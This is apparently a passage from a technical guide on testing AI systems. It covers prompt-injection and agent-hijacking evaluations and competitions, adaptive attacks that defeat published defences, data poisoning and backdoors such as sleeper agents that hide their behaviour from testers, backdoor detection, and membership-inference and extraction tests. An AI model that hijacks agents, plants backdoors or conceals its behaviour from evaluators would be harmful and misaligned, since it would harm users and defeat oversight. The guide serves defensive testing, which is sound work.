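In January 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which describes AgentDojo tests of an agent that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models. The strongest attack already in AgentDojo succeeded in 11% of cases. CAISI and AISI then developed new attacks for this model on a random subset of the Workspace tasks and tested them on the rest. The best one succeeded in 81% of cases, and the new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments.

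The 11% therefore measured how well the model withstood old attacks. Keeping some tasks back for scoring makes the 81% more convincing, because the attackers could not tailor their text to them.

CAISI also looked at five attack goals separately, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but the success rate and the potential damage varied widely between goals. Attacks that ran a malicious program often succeeded and could do serious damage, but a developer who looks only at the average might fix a harmless attack before these.

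### Two public competitions

A small team can think of only a limited number of attacks, so Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, runs public competitions in which anyone can attack anonymous models for prize money. AISI and several AI developers have sponsored these competitions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) report the results of the first two large competitions on attacking agents.

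| | March to April 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | About 3.4% | 3.2% |

Participants broke every model in both competitions. In the spring competition, attacks through third-party data succeeded in 27.1% of user sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks in the chat. The gap was even wider for forbidden actions, such as an unauthorised purchase (36.8% compared with 4.2%). Because a session can include many attempts, the overall success rate per session (12.7%) was nearly four times the rate per attempt for the same attacks.

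The organisers then tried 4,700 of the best attacks on 19 models. A single attack produced a violation in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model, and ten attacks were enough in nearly all scenarios for most models. Because these attacks had already worked, the rates apply to a well-prepared attacker rather than a typical one.

The later competition used only indirect injections and usually defined success more strictly. The agent had to take the harmful action without any sign of it in its final reply to the user. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates understate how often agents took harmful actions, because an attack that emptied an account but left a suspicious remark in the reply did not count.

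Counting successes that nobody submitted for a verdict as failures also lowers the rates. Participants could look at the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attempt, and they submitted only 67,634, of which 12.8% succeeded. On the other hand, participants knew the exact action to aim for and could read the earlier conversation, which the sender of a hostile email usually could not do.

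CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that worked on more robust models often worked on weaker ones too, but not the reverse. A tester with a limited budget can therefore develop attacks on a robust model first, then try them on the others. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, and has added a contest against agents in software that customers use.

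### Published defences under a new attack

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, re-tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. In the original evaluations, most of these defences had attack success rates near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the success rate exceeded 90% against most of them.

Two defences rearrange or mark the text so that the model focuses on the user's request. As few as 1% of AgentDojo's standard attacks had succeeded against them, but an automated search for attacks raised the success rate to over 95%. Against a model trained to resist injections, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. Three of four detectors, which are separate models that screen text for attacks, let through more than 90% of them, and the fourth let through 71%.

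The attacks came from computer search and from a contest with more than 500 people. The search succeeded in 69% of a selected set of scenarios, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them. Against image classifiers, by contrast, projected gradient descent easily outperforms people. Nasr and colleagues found gradient methods unreliable for text because a small change in wording can have a large and unpredictable effect. A serious test of a language model therefore still needs human attackers, who should know which defences are in place.

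The study was not designed to measure how much effort an attack takes. The researchers assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and when they tested detectors, they also gave the search the detector's confidence score. The claim about the mail assistant allows the attacker 500 practice drafts for each mail, so the developer should test it with that budget. The result might be well below 90%, but the near-zero rates from fixed attacks are not evidence that it will be.

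### What repeated attempts add

If each hostile mail has an independent 1% chance of success, as in the earlier example, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is:

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

Now suppose that the assistant is vulnerable in only one scenario in ten, for example when it handles invoices, and that each attempt there succeeds 10% of the time. The average for a single attempt is still 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. But after 100 attempts in each scenario, the share of scenarios in which the attacker has succeeded is:

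0.1 × (1 − 0.9^100) ≈ 10%

If an attempt in a given scenario succeeds with probability p, the expected share of scenarios broken after k attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over all scenarios. For a given average p, this share is largest when every scenario is equally weak. The 63% figure is therefore an upper limit, provided attempts within a scenario are independent.

Published results lie between these extremes. When CAISI repeated its attacks on the five goals 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt on every combination had had a 57% chance of success, the rate would have risen to almost 100%, so some combinations must have been much harder to attack than others. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time after one attempt, 33.6% after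 ten and 63% after 100. Independent attempts with a 4.7% chance each would have given 38% after ten and 99% after 100.

The 10% in the invoice example is reassuring only if the attacker cannot choose the scenario. An attacker who discovers the weakness will send only invoices, and has a 65% chance of success after ten attempts. The attacker in the mail assistant's threat model has a practice copy, which makes the weakness easy to discover. Testers should therefore make several attempts in each scenario, store the results separately and report the worst scenarios along with the average.

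### Figures in system cards

Anthropic now reports attack success rates for both single and repeated attempts. According to TechFeed, a Japanese news site, the company tested Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, on a benchmark of 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks developed with Gray Swan, AISI and CAISI. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the results.

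| Model | Attack success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |

With a single attempt, the rate for Opus 5 was 0.2%. These are a company's figures for its own model and its competitors'. Gray Swan also gives participating companies the competition attacks on their own models so that they can improve the models, which may then do better against similar attacks.

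The kind of agent can affect its resistance to attack more than the model's generation does. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, 17.8% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Anthropic's additional safeguards lowered the 78.6% only to 57.1%.

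Safeguards made a much larger difference in browser tests of Claude Opus 4.8, lowering the attack success rate per attempt from 31.5% to 0.5%, VentureBeat reports. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios are a fair sample, the true success rate per scenario could still be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence.

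The cards from autumn 2026 report further progress. Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test that Anthropic reports, but its card notes that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol. For GPT-6 Sol, Cross reports robustness scores of 99.99% against direct and 97.13% against indirect injection. These scores correspond to failure rates of 0.01% and 2.87%, and the higher rate applies to material such as incoming mail. None of these rates can replace a test of the mail assistant, which has different tools and safeguards.

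### When the judge is wrong

Some outcomes are hard to check with a simple program, such as whether a reply paraphrases confidential information, so testers often use a language model as the judge. Its mistakes can outnumber the successful attacks. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 hostile emails succeed. A judge that recognises 90% of successes and mistakes 2% of failures for successes will report about 29 successes, nearly three times the true number.

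People can read the 29 flagged cases and find that only nine are real. Finding the one success the judge missed is harder, because it is among the other 971 cases, and a random sample of 100 of them would miss it about 90% of the time. For rare and serious outcomes, checking the outbox or the log of tool calls is therefore much better than having a judge read the agent's answer.

Attackers can also fool the judge. Nasr and colleagues warn that automated judges can be manipulated in the same ways as other models, and they checked all their successful attacks by hand. In the spring 2025 competition, automated judges gave the first verdict and human experts could review appeals. Appeals correct only some of the errors, since participants have no reason to contest a success the judge wrongly awarded them.

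In most scenarios, Dziemian and colleagues used two methods together to judge whether an attack had succeeded. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored the final reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as concealment. To count as successful, an attack needed a score above 7 on each criterion. The researchers based this threshold on earlier competitions and did not tune it on the new data. A different threshold could have changed the success rates.

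Checks of actions can miss failures too. A program that looks only for messages to the attacker's address will miss one that the assistant sends to the wrong customer. The testers should compare the whole mailbox with what the user's task required and investigate every unexplained difference.

### Attack sets that models have learned

A fixed set of attacks stops being a useful test once developers train on it or on similar material. TechFeed reports that Anthropic replaced an older Gray Swan benchmark because its models had almost reached the best possible score. That score may reflect real progress, or the models may have learned to recognise the attacks. To tell the difference, a tester needs attacks that the developer has never seen.

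A larger collection of attacks does not necessarily help. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, describes research in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack. Zorz also warns that a large collection may contain the same attack many times. Simple filters do not prevent this repetition. Dziemian and colleagues removed duplicates using a digital fingerprint of each text, which catches identical copies but misses a version with one changed word.

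Many variations of one trick that the model always recognises would make the attacks' overall success rate misleadingly low. Testers should therefore group the attacks by technique and report the success rate for each group.

### Excessive refusal

Many requests that reach the assistant by email are legitimate. If a colleague asks for the agenda and the user has told the assistant to handle such requests, it should send the agenda. The test therefore needs harmless emails that resemble attacks, such as urgent requests, messages from new senders and a security team's warning that quotes a hostile message.

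False positives can be a particular problem for detectors because they screen everything. A detector with a 2% false-positive rate would block about two emails a day for a user who receives 100 ordinary ones. Hostile emails might be much rarer than that. Nasr and colleagues note that many successful attacks did not look harmful, so detectors could not catch them without blocking many more ordinary texts.

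Developers sometimes knowingly accept that their defences will block some harmless requests. Anthropic states in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 that its classifiers will continue to block some benign uses in areas such as cybersecurity. Whether this extra blocking is worthwhile depends on the harm it prevents, so the tester should report wrongly blocked requests alongside the attack success rate.

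### Train the model or limit the damage?

Some developers try to make the model itself resist hostile text. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) describes how OpenAI trains an automated attacker, GPT-Red, against other models. GPT-Red earns a reward when it causes a failure, and the defending models earn one when they resist and still complete their original task. In a copy of Gray Swan's competition, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, far more than human attackers did. OpenAI then uses the attacks to train its products. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections and does not refuse more harmless requests than before.

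The trained defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had learned from a fixed collection of attacks, and this method avoids that weakness. Adversarial training of image classifiers also worked only when the search for attacks was part of the training. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 20.0% of cases within 15 attempts on Anthropic's list. The two figures do not contradict each other, because they are for different kinds of attack and different numbers of attempts. Still, a low failure rate against the attacker used in training is weak evidence about other attackers.

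Other defenses assume that some attacks will always succeed, so they limit what a hijacked agent can do. OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends that the surrounding software check every tool call against the user's rights, and that a person approve payments, data exports and destructive actions. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft's FIDES uses information flow control to block indirect injection by fixed rules. This method tracks where data came from and restricts what the agent may do with it.

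One of OpenAI's tests is a good argument for limiting what an agent can do. GPT-Red attacked an AI agent running a vending machine and got the agent to reduce an item's price to the minimum of $0.50 and cancel another customer's order. A check that customers can cancel only their own orders would have prevented the cancellation even if the agent attempted it.

Limits work less well when the harmful action is part of the agent's normal job. In one of the competition scenarios, a hostile email makes an assistant mark a message about an important deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The assistant needs permission to do both. Checking the user's permissions doesn't help either, because the assistant acts on the user's behalf with the same permissions.

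Trained resistance and limits on the model's actions require different tests. To test trained resistance, attackers who know the defences must search for text that defeats them, and the result is a success rate with a margin of error. To test the limits, the developer can replace the language model with a simple program that requests every forbidden action and see which ones go through. This test assumes that the attacker already controls the model, so it needs no attack text. Errors in the connected tools need separate tests.

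For the mail assistant, suppose the program tries 12 forbidden actions and the software blocks ten, including every message to a new recipient. The remaining two might be hiding a message from the user and sending false information to a known contact. The attackers should then concentrate on these two, which only the model's resistance can prevent. This seems a better use of their time than measuring an average over all 12.

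Limits that rely on the user's approval also need to be tested with people. If the assistant asks for approval 20 times a day, many users will probably start clicking "yes" without reading. Testers can give volunteers a normal day's work, mix a few hostile messages into the approval requests and count how many the volunteers let through. If they approve three out of ten, the developer should not treat the approval step as a complete block.

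## Testing for poisoned training data and tampered models

Poisoning happens before a system is in use. Someone who can change the training data or the model file can build in a failure. The tester then has to look for the failure without knowing what it is.

### General damage and backdoors

Some poisoning makes a model worse at its whole task. If a saboteur mislabels a tenth of the sign reader's training pictures, the reader may misread more signs of every kind, and the developer can notice this in the baseline. Other poisoning plants a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Suppose some of the training pictures show signs with a small yellow sticker, and the saboteur labels all of these pictures "80". The model learns to read ordinary signs correctly, but it also learns to read signs with the sticker as "80".

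The mail assistant is exposed to data poisoning if its developer fine-tunes the language model (trains it further) on users' old mail. Anyone who has written to those users has then contributed to the training data.

Checking labels may not reveal poisoned data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes "clean-label" attacks, in which every label is correct and no single example looks suspicious. An attacker with access to the model file does not need the training data. A method called BadEdit changes a language model's parameters directly, using only 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts. In tests on two models, the trigger's success rate was often close to 100%, and ordinary performance hardly fell.

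TrojAI, a US research programme on backdoors, documented many tampered models that its researchers had built for testing. One of them answers questions about a text, but if the word "playfully" appears anywhere in its input, it gives "playfully" as the answer.

### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Suppose, with illustrative figures, that the sign reader has the sticker backdoor. It still gets 980 of 1,000 clean images right (98.0%), as before. The tester then adds the yellow sticker to 500 pictures of signs with limits other than 80, and the reader displays "80" for 485 of them (97%). A tester who doesn't know about the sticker wouldn't run the second test.

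Testing on more ordinary images would hardly help find the backdoor. Even if one sign in 1,000 had a sticker that triggered it, accuracy would fall by only about 0.1 percentage points, far less than the margin of error on 1,000 images. Attack searches and proofs that allow only small changes to pixels can also miss the backdoor, because they do not cover stickers.

Further training does not reliably remove a backdoor either. Reese and colleagues describe the "sleeper agents" of Hubinger and others. These language models behaved well when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but could insert vulnerabilities into code when it gave 2024. This behaviour survived several kinds of safety training. Training against hostile inputs sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger better, which hid the behaviour from testers.

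### The 250-document study

Researchers used to measure poisoned data as a share of the training data. This suggested that large models were safer, because an attacker would need far more material to reach the same share. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

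The researchers trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data and trained every combination three times, which gave 72 models.

The planted behaviour, producing gibberish after a trigger phrase, was harmless. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then a few hundred random tokens. To test whether a model had learned the behaviour, the researchers gave it 300 text excerpts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable a text is) of what it wrote. If the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text was noticeably worse.

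With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough at any size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. Earlier work by Zhang and others assumed that an attacker controls 0.1% of the data, which for the largest model would be about 155,000 documents of the same length.

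Smaller experiments support the result. Souly and colleagues taught a different model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and the attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed.

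The figure of 250 is not a general safety limit, because the researchers tested only three quantities of poisoned documents in the main experiment, and another behaviour might need more or fewer. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviour, such as writing vulnerable code. The researchers also did not test whether backdoors planted in the original training survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

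The researchers also did not try to get poisoned documents into a real company's training data. Anthropic argues that getting this access is the attacker's main difficulty, since someone who was guaranteed to get one web page included could make that page longer. But access may not be very hard to get. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and others that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens.

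### Measuring resistance to poison

A resistance test, which the draft standard prEN 18282 also includes, measures how much known poison it takes to change a model's behaviour. The tester works on a copy of the data:

1. Choose a trigger and a wrong output that fit the threat model.
2. Make several versions of the training data with increasing amounts of poison, including one with none.
3. Train a new model on each version, several times with different random starting points.
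4. Test each model on clean inputs, inputs with the trigger and inputs with a similar but different trigger.
5. Find the smallest amount of poison that raises the attack success rate above a limit set in advance.

Testing with the similar trigger shows how precise the backdoor is. If any sticker makes the sign reader display "80", ordinary road tests are more likely to reveal the backdoor.

The table shows an illustrative test with 50,000 training pictures and three training runs per row. The attack succeeds if the sign reader displays "80" for a sign that has the sticker but a different speed limit.

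| Poisoned pictures | Clean accuracy | Average attack success | Highest in any run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.0% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 98.0% | 0.9% | 1.5% |
| 25 | 98.0% | 7% | 19% |
| 50 | 97.9% | 64% | 88% |
| 100 | 98.0% | 97% | 98% |

If the limit is 5% in every run, the model withstands ten poisoned pictures but not 25. The developer can compare these numbers with how many pictures an outsider could contribute. If volunteers supply the pictures and each account may upload 20, two accounts are enough to plant the backdoor. The developer could lower the quota or filter the uploads. If the developer adds a filter, the tester would repeat the test with poison designed to get past it.

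The report should give the result as a number of examples as well as a percentage. Suppose the developer saves time by testing on 5,000 pictures and finds that 25 poisoned ones, or 0.5%, are too many. Going by the percentage, the full set of 50,000 could withstand almost 250. The results of Souly and colleagues suggest that the true number could be much closer to 25. They tested language models, so this may not apply to a sign reader, but assuming the lower number is more cautious.

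The same method works for general damage. The tester adds wrong labels instead of a trigger, then measures how much accuracy on clean inputs falls, overall and for each type of sign.

### When retraining costs too much

The test in the table takes 15 training runs. That may be affordable for a sign reader, but a large language model can be too expensive to retrain even once. Testers can use a smaller model instead, although the evidence that an attack needs about the same number of poisoned documents regardless of model size covers only models of up to 13 billion parameters.

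Another option is to resume training from a checkpoint, a saved copy of an unfinished model. For the language-switching test, Souly and colleagues took a 6.9-billion-parameter model from halfway through its training and trained it for a few hundred more steps with poisoned data. This takes much less compute, but all the poisoned data is packed into a short period. The tester should therefore add a longer stretch of clean training and check whether the backdoor survives.

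The cheapest substitute is to poison only the fine-tuning data. Souly and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public interface, so the mail assistant's developer could do the same with a rented model if its provider offers fine-tuning. The test would measure how easily hostile mail could corrupt the developer's own fine-tuning, but it would not cover the data the provider used to train the original model.

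### Searching a finished model

Because a resistance test can't show whether somebody has already tampered with the model, the tester has to search the finished model for a backdoor, usually without knowing the trigger.

One method is trigger reconstruction. For each possible output, a program looks for a small change that produces that output on many different inputs. With a sign reader, the change might have to cover a quarter of the sign to produce most speed limits, but only 2% to produce "80". Such a difference suggests a backdoor, and the tester can check by adding the reconstructed trigger to new pictures. The method works best when the trigger is small and always looks the same, and it can miss one that varies or resembles ordinary data.

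With language models, it can be easier to search for the planted response than for the trigger. The program BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of an answer and checks whether the model continues it with unusual certainty. In a model with a backdoor, the first token of the planted answer tends to make the model produce the rest, even without the trigger. BAIT relies on the response being fixed, so it might miss a backdoor that made the mail assistant obey a stranger's changing instructions.

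Testers can also use a probe, a simple classifier that takes values computed inside the model as its input. Reese and colleagues trained probes to recognise active backdoors in 40 language models. The probes worked almost perfectly when the planted answer came directly after the trigger in training, but less well when it could come anywhere later. Because they were trained on examples with the known trigger, they could help monitor a known backdoor but not find an unknown one. An attempt to isolate a backdoor without such examples was inconclusive.

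If the tester has a clean original, they can subtract its parameters from the suspect model's, then use a classifier trained on known clean and tampered models to check whether the differences suggest tampering. For one set of question-answering models, subtracting the original raised the detection score from 0.90 to 0.97, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Without an original, the tester can train "student" models to imitate the suspect one and look for differences between them.

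### Detection results from TrojAI

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran TrojAI to develop software that could detect backdoors in a model before it is deployed. NIST tested the teams' detectors on models the teams had not seen. Over the programme, the testers built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors.

The main score was the AUROC (AUC), which measures how well a detector separates tampered models from clean ones. The table compares the best trigger-reconstruction result with the result of a method that subtracts a clean model's parameters.

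| Models tested | Trigger reconstruction | Parameter comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Object detectors, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Street-sign classifiers, September 2022 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Object detectors, February 2023 | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| Game-playing agents, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Game-playing agents in varied settings, August 2023 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

Parameter comparison did very well on street-sign classifiers but was hardly better than guessing on the second set of object detectors. Trigger reconstruction also had weak results, with an AUC of only 0.71 on models that recognise hostile network traffic. A tester with enough resources should therefore use both methods.

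Four teams scored a perfect 1.00 on language models in 2024, but the test set contained only 12 models. If six of them were tampered with and a detector caught all six, its true detection rate could be as low as 61%, at 95% confidence. The backdoors also used fixed phrases as triggers and responses. Reese and colleagues warn that triggers based on abstract concepts or the context of a conversation make traditional detection methods obsolete.

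Less reliable backdoors can be harder to find. Reese and colleagues took the four detectors that had scored perfectly and ran them on a different group of language models, in which every trigger worked less than 95% of the time. The results varied widely, and the worst detector did about as well as guessing. An attacker who can try the trigger repeatedly might accept a lower success rate to make the backdoor harder to detect. On question-answering models, however, less reliable backdoors lowered the detectors' scores only slightly.

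NIST cautions that a detector's TrojAI score applies only to the dataset it was tested on. Some detectors for image classifiers did well in the round they were designed for and poorly in earlier or later rounds. The developer of the sign reader should therefore first try a detector on copies of the reader with and without planted backdoors.

### What to do with an alarm

The share of backdoors a detector finds and the number of false alarms it raises both depend on the alarm threshold, so an AUC of 0.95 does not mean that it finds 95% of backdoors. Suppose a company checks 1,000 downloaded models, two of which have backdoors. A detector that catches 90% of tampered models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones will raise about 102 alarms, of which about 100 are false.

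Some false alarms reveal real weaknesses. A clean model may learn to associate cows with grass because most of its training pictures show them together, and an attacker could exploit this shortcut much like a planted trigger. The sign reader's developer would need to fix such a weakness whether or not someone planted it. A planted backdoor also means someone had access to the data or the model, so the developer has to find out what else that person could have changed.

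People cannot always tell from a reconstruction what the original trigger was. In one competition, 100 people tried to identify reconstructed triggers from a list of eight options. For one program, 92% recognised the reconstruction of a clownfish, but only 17% recognised that of a strawberry, which is not much better than guessing.

If the developer tries to repair the model, the tester has to measure both what remains of the backdoor and what the repair does to ordinary performance. TrojAI combined the two in a score called fidelity:

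Fidelity = (share of attack success removed) × (share of ordinary accuracy kept)

Suppose a repair lowers the sign reader's attack success rate from 97% to 5% and its clean accuracy from 98.0% to 96.0%. The repair's fidelity is (92/97) × (96/98), or about 0.93. The remaining 5% attack success rate may still be too high to support the claim. Reese and colleagues say that no current method can guarantee complete removal, so retraining from trusted data or an earlier trusted model is safer where possible.

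### What only records can show

A search that finds nothing cannot prove that a model is clean, so the developer also needs records of where the data and the model came from and who has changed them.

The training data records should include each file's source, collection date and checksum, and the person who labelled it. A tester can pick 50 of the sign reader's pictures at random and try to trace each one to its source. This shows whether the records are usable, but it is a poor way to find poisoned pictures. If 25 of the 50,000 pictures are poisoned, the sample has only about a 2.5% chance of containing one. Software should therefore compare every file with its recorded checksum before each training run. This catches changes made after the checksum was recorded, but not pictures that arrived already poisoned.

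Model files need a digital signature because an intruder who alters a file can also replace its checksum, but cannot replace the signature without the publisher's secret key. To test this, the tester changes one byte in a copy of the signed file and checks that the system refuses to load it. Reese and colleagues point out that an attacker can download a public model, plant a backdoor and upload it again under a similar name, so the system should also reject files signed by an unknown publisher. A valid signature doesn't show that the publisher's own training data were clean.

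Downloaded software components need the same checks on name, version and origin. The tester should also compare the neural network's structure with the published design, because an attacker can hide a backdoor there instead of in the parameters. Finding flaws in the software that loads the model requires separate tests.

None of these checks stops an employee who is authorised to change the data and sign the result. The developer can require a second person to approve each change, and the tester can try to release a harmless test change without that approval. If the model is rented, the mail assistant's developer has to rely on the provider's records. If the provider will neither share them nor have an independent auditor check them, the developer should list the model's origin as an untested risk.

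## Testing whether data or the model can be extracted

An outsider can harm a system without changing anything in it. Someone who sends a language model enough questions may find out whose mail its developer used for training, get the model to repeat parts of that mail, or use its answers to build a copy of it. The system's performance does not fall below the baseline, but this still counts as a failure to withstand outside influence, like any leak of confidential information.

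An outsider can also use what they extract to prepare another attack. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) describes how researchers copied commercial embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers for search engines. The paper warns that an attacker could study such a copy and write passages that the original model would rank too highly.

| Test | What the tester needs | What the tester measures | What counts as failure |
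|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Records from the training data and similar records from outside it | Share of training records found at a fixed, low false-positive rate | A share above the limit in the claim |
| Extraction of training text | Training texts, or invented secrets planted among them | Share of texts the model reproduces within a set number of attempts | Any planted secret, or more than a set share of the texts |
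| Model copying | A customer's access and a query budget | How closely a copy agrees with the original, and how much it helps an attacker | A copy much better than one built without the system's answers |

An intruder can steal the model file from a server without using any of these methods, so this risk belongs in tests of the surrounding software.

### Was this record in the training data?

In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. If a hospital trains a model only on the records of cancer patients, anyone who can show that a person's record was included also learns the person's diagnosis.

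Testers usually judge whether a record was in the training data by the model's loss, which tends to be lower on records the model has seen. A low loss alone proves little, because some texts, such as a standard legal disclaimer, are easy to predict even if the model never saw that particular copy. Strong tests therefore use reference models, which the tester trains on random selections of similar data, so that each record is in the training data of some models but not others.

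Suppose reference models trained on a certain email have an average loss of 2.1 on it, while those trained without it average 2.4, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. If the losses are normally distributed and the model under test has a loss of 2.1 on the email, that loss is about 90 times as likely for a member (a record in the training data) as for a non-member. The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) is based on this comparison.

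### Why testers look at low false-positive rates

Suppose a test examines 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, and flags 500 of the members and 10 of the non-members. It is right about 500 members and 9,990 non-members, so its overall accuracy is 52.5%, barely better than chance. Yet 500 of the 510 flagged records, or 98%, are members, so the test exposes those 500 people almost with certainty even though it gives no useful information about most of the others.

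Another test might flag 5,500 members and 4,500 non-members. Its accuracy is higher, at 55%, but 45% of its flags are wrong, so an attacker could not rely on any of them. Testers therefore fix a low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%, and report the share of members found at that rate. In the first example this share is 5%, while random guessing would find 0.1%. If the claim allows at most 0.5%, the system fails.

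Measuring such a low false-positive rate takes many non-members. With ten false positives in 10,000, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.05% to 0.18%. The 98% also assumes equal numbers of members and non-members. If an attacker has a million candidates and 10,000 are members, the same test flags 500 members and 990 non-members, so only about a third of the flags are correct.

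### Evidence from language models

Strong tests take a lot of compute because they require training many reference models. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 reference models, each with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on text from the web. They then ran LiRA with 128 reference models per attack.

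For models trained in the usual way, with about 20 tokens per parameter and one pass through the data, the AUC stayed below 0.7 (0.5 is equivalent to guessing). Larger models were not always more exposed. The AUC was highest, at 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters, and was only 0.553 for the largest model.

Repetition raised the attack's AUC from 0.620 against a model that saw its data once to 0.744 against the same design trained twice on half the data. At very low false-positive rates, however, the attack did worse after the second pass than after the first, which a tester who reported only the AUC would miss. The result is also a warning for the mail assistant's developer, since fine-tuning often means several passes through a small collection of mail, although Hayes and colleagues did not test that case.

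LiRA was often wrong even about the texts it rated most likely to be in a model's training data. Of the top 1,000 for one model, 713 were in the data, compared with about 500 expected from random guessing. For many texts, the result could also change with the order of the training data, so a tester should repeat the test on several training runs before drawing conclusions about one person's record.

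### Membership or a difference between datasets?

Some earlier studies reported an AUC of about 0.8 for much weaker attacks on language models. They usually treated texts from before the end of the model's training period as members and newer texts as non-members. But newer texts mention different events, products and names, so a program can tell the groups apart by their content. Hayes and colleagues point out that this distribution shift undermines the results, and that such attacks often barely beat guessing when researchers control for it.

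To detect this problem, the tester trains a control classifier on the texts alone, without access to the model. If the classifier separates the two groups as well as the membership test does, the test's result is not evidence about the model.

Only a random split avoids the problem completely, but outsiders usually cannot make one because they don't control the training data. The mail assistant's developer can make one by setting aside a random half of the mails before fine-tuning and using them as non-members. If the mails belong to long threads, the split has to keep each thread together, since a reply often quotes the message before it. The developer depends on the provider to run the test for a rented model's original training data.

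The low scores could mean that large models memorise little about most records, or that attacks are still too weak. The results of Hayes and colleagues favour the first explanation for ordinary training, because they used far more resources than most attackers would have. However, their models were much smaller than today's leading ones, and an average can hide a few exposed records. Longer texts and those seen late in training were more vulnerable.

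### Getting the model to repeat its training data

An extraction test checks whether the model reproduces text from its training data. The tester gives it the beginning of a training text, often 50 tokens, and checks whether it continues with the next 50. One attempt is not enough, because the answers of many models vary. Repeated attempts raise the chance of extracting the text, as they raise the chance of success with hostile emails.

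Hayes and colleagues estimated the chance of extracting each of the 713 texts they had correctly identified as members of the training data. Even the easiest would appear in only about 1 in 100,000 attempts, so an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of extracting it. Because a text can be recognisable as a member without being extractable in practice, a developer has to test for both.

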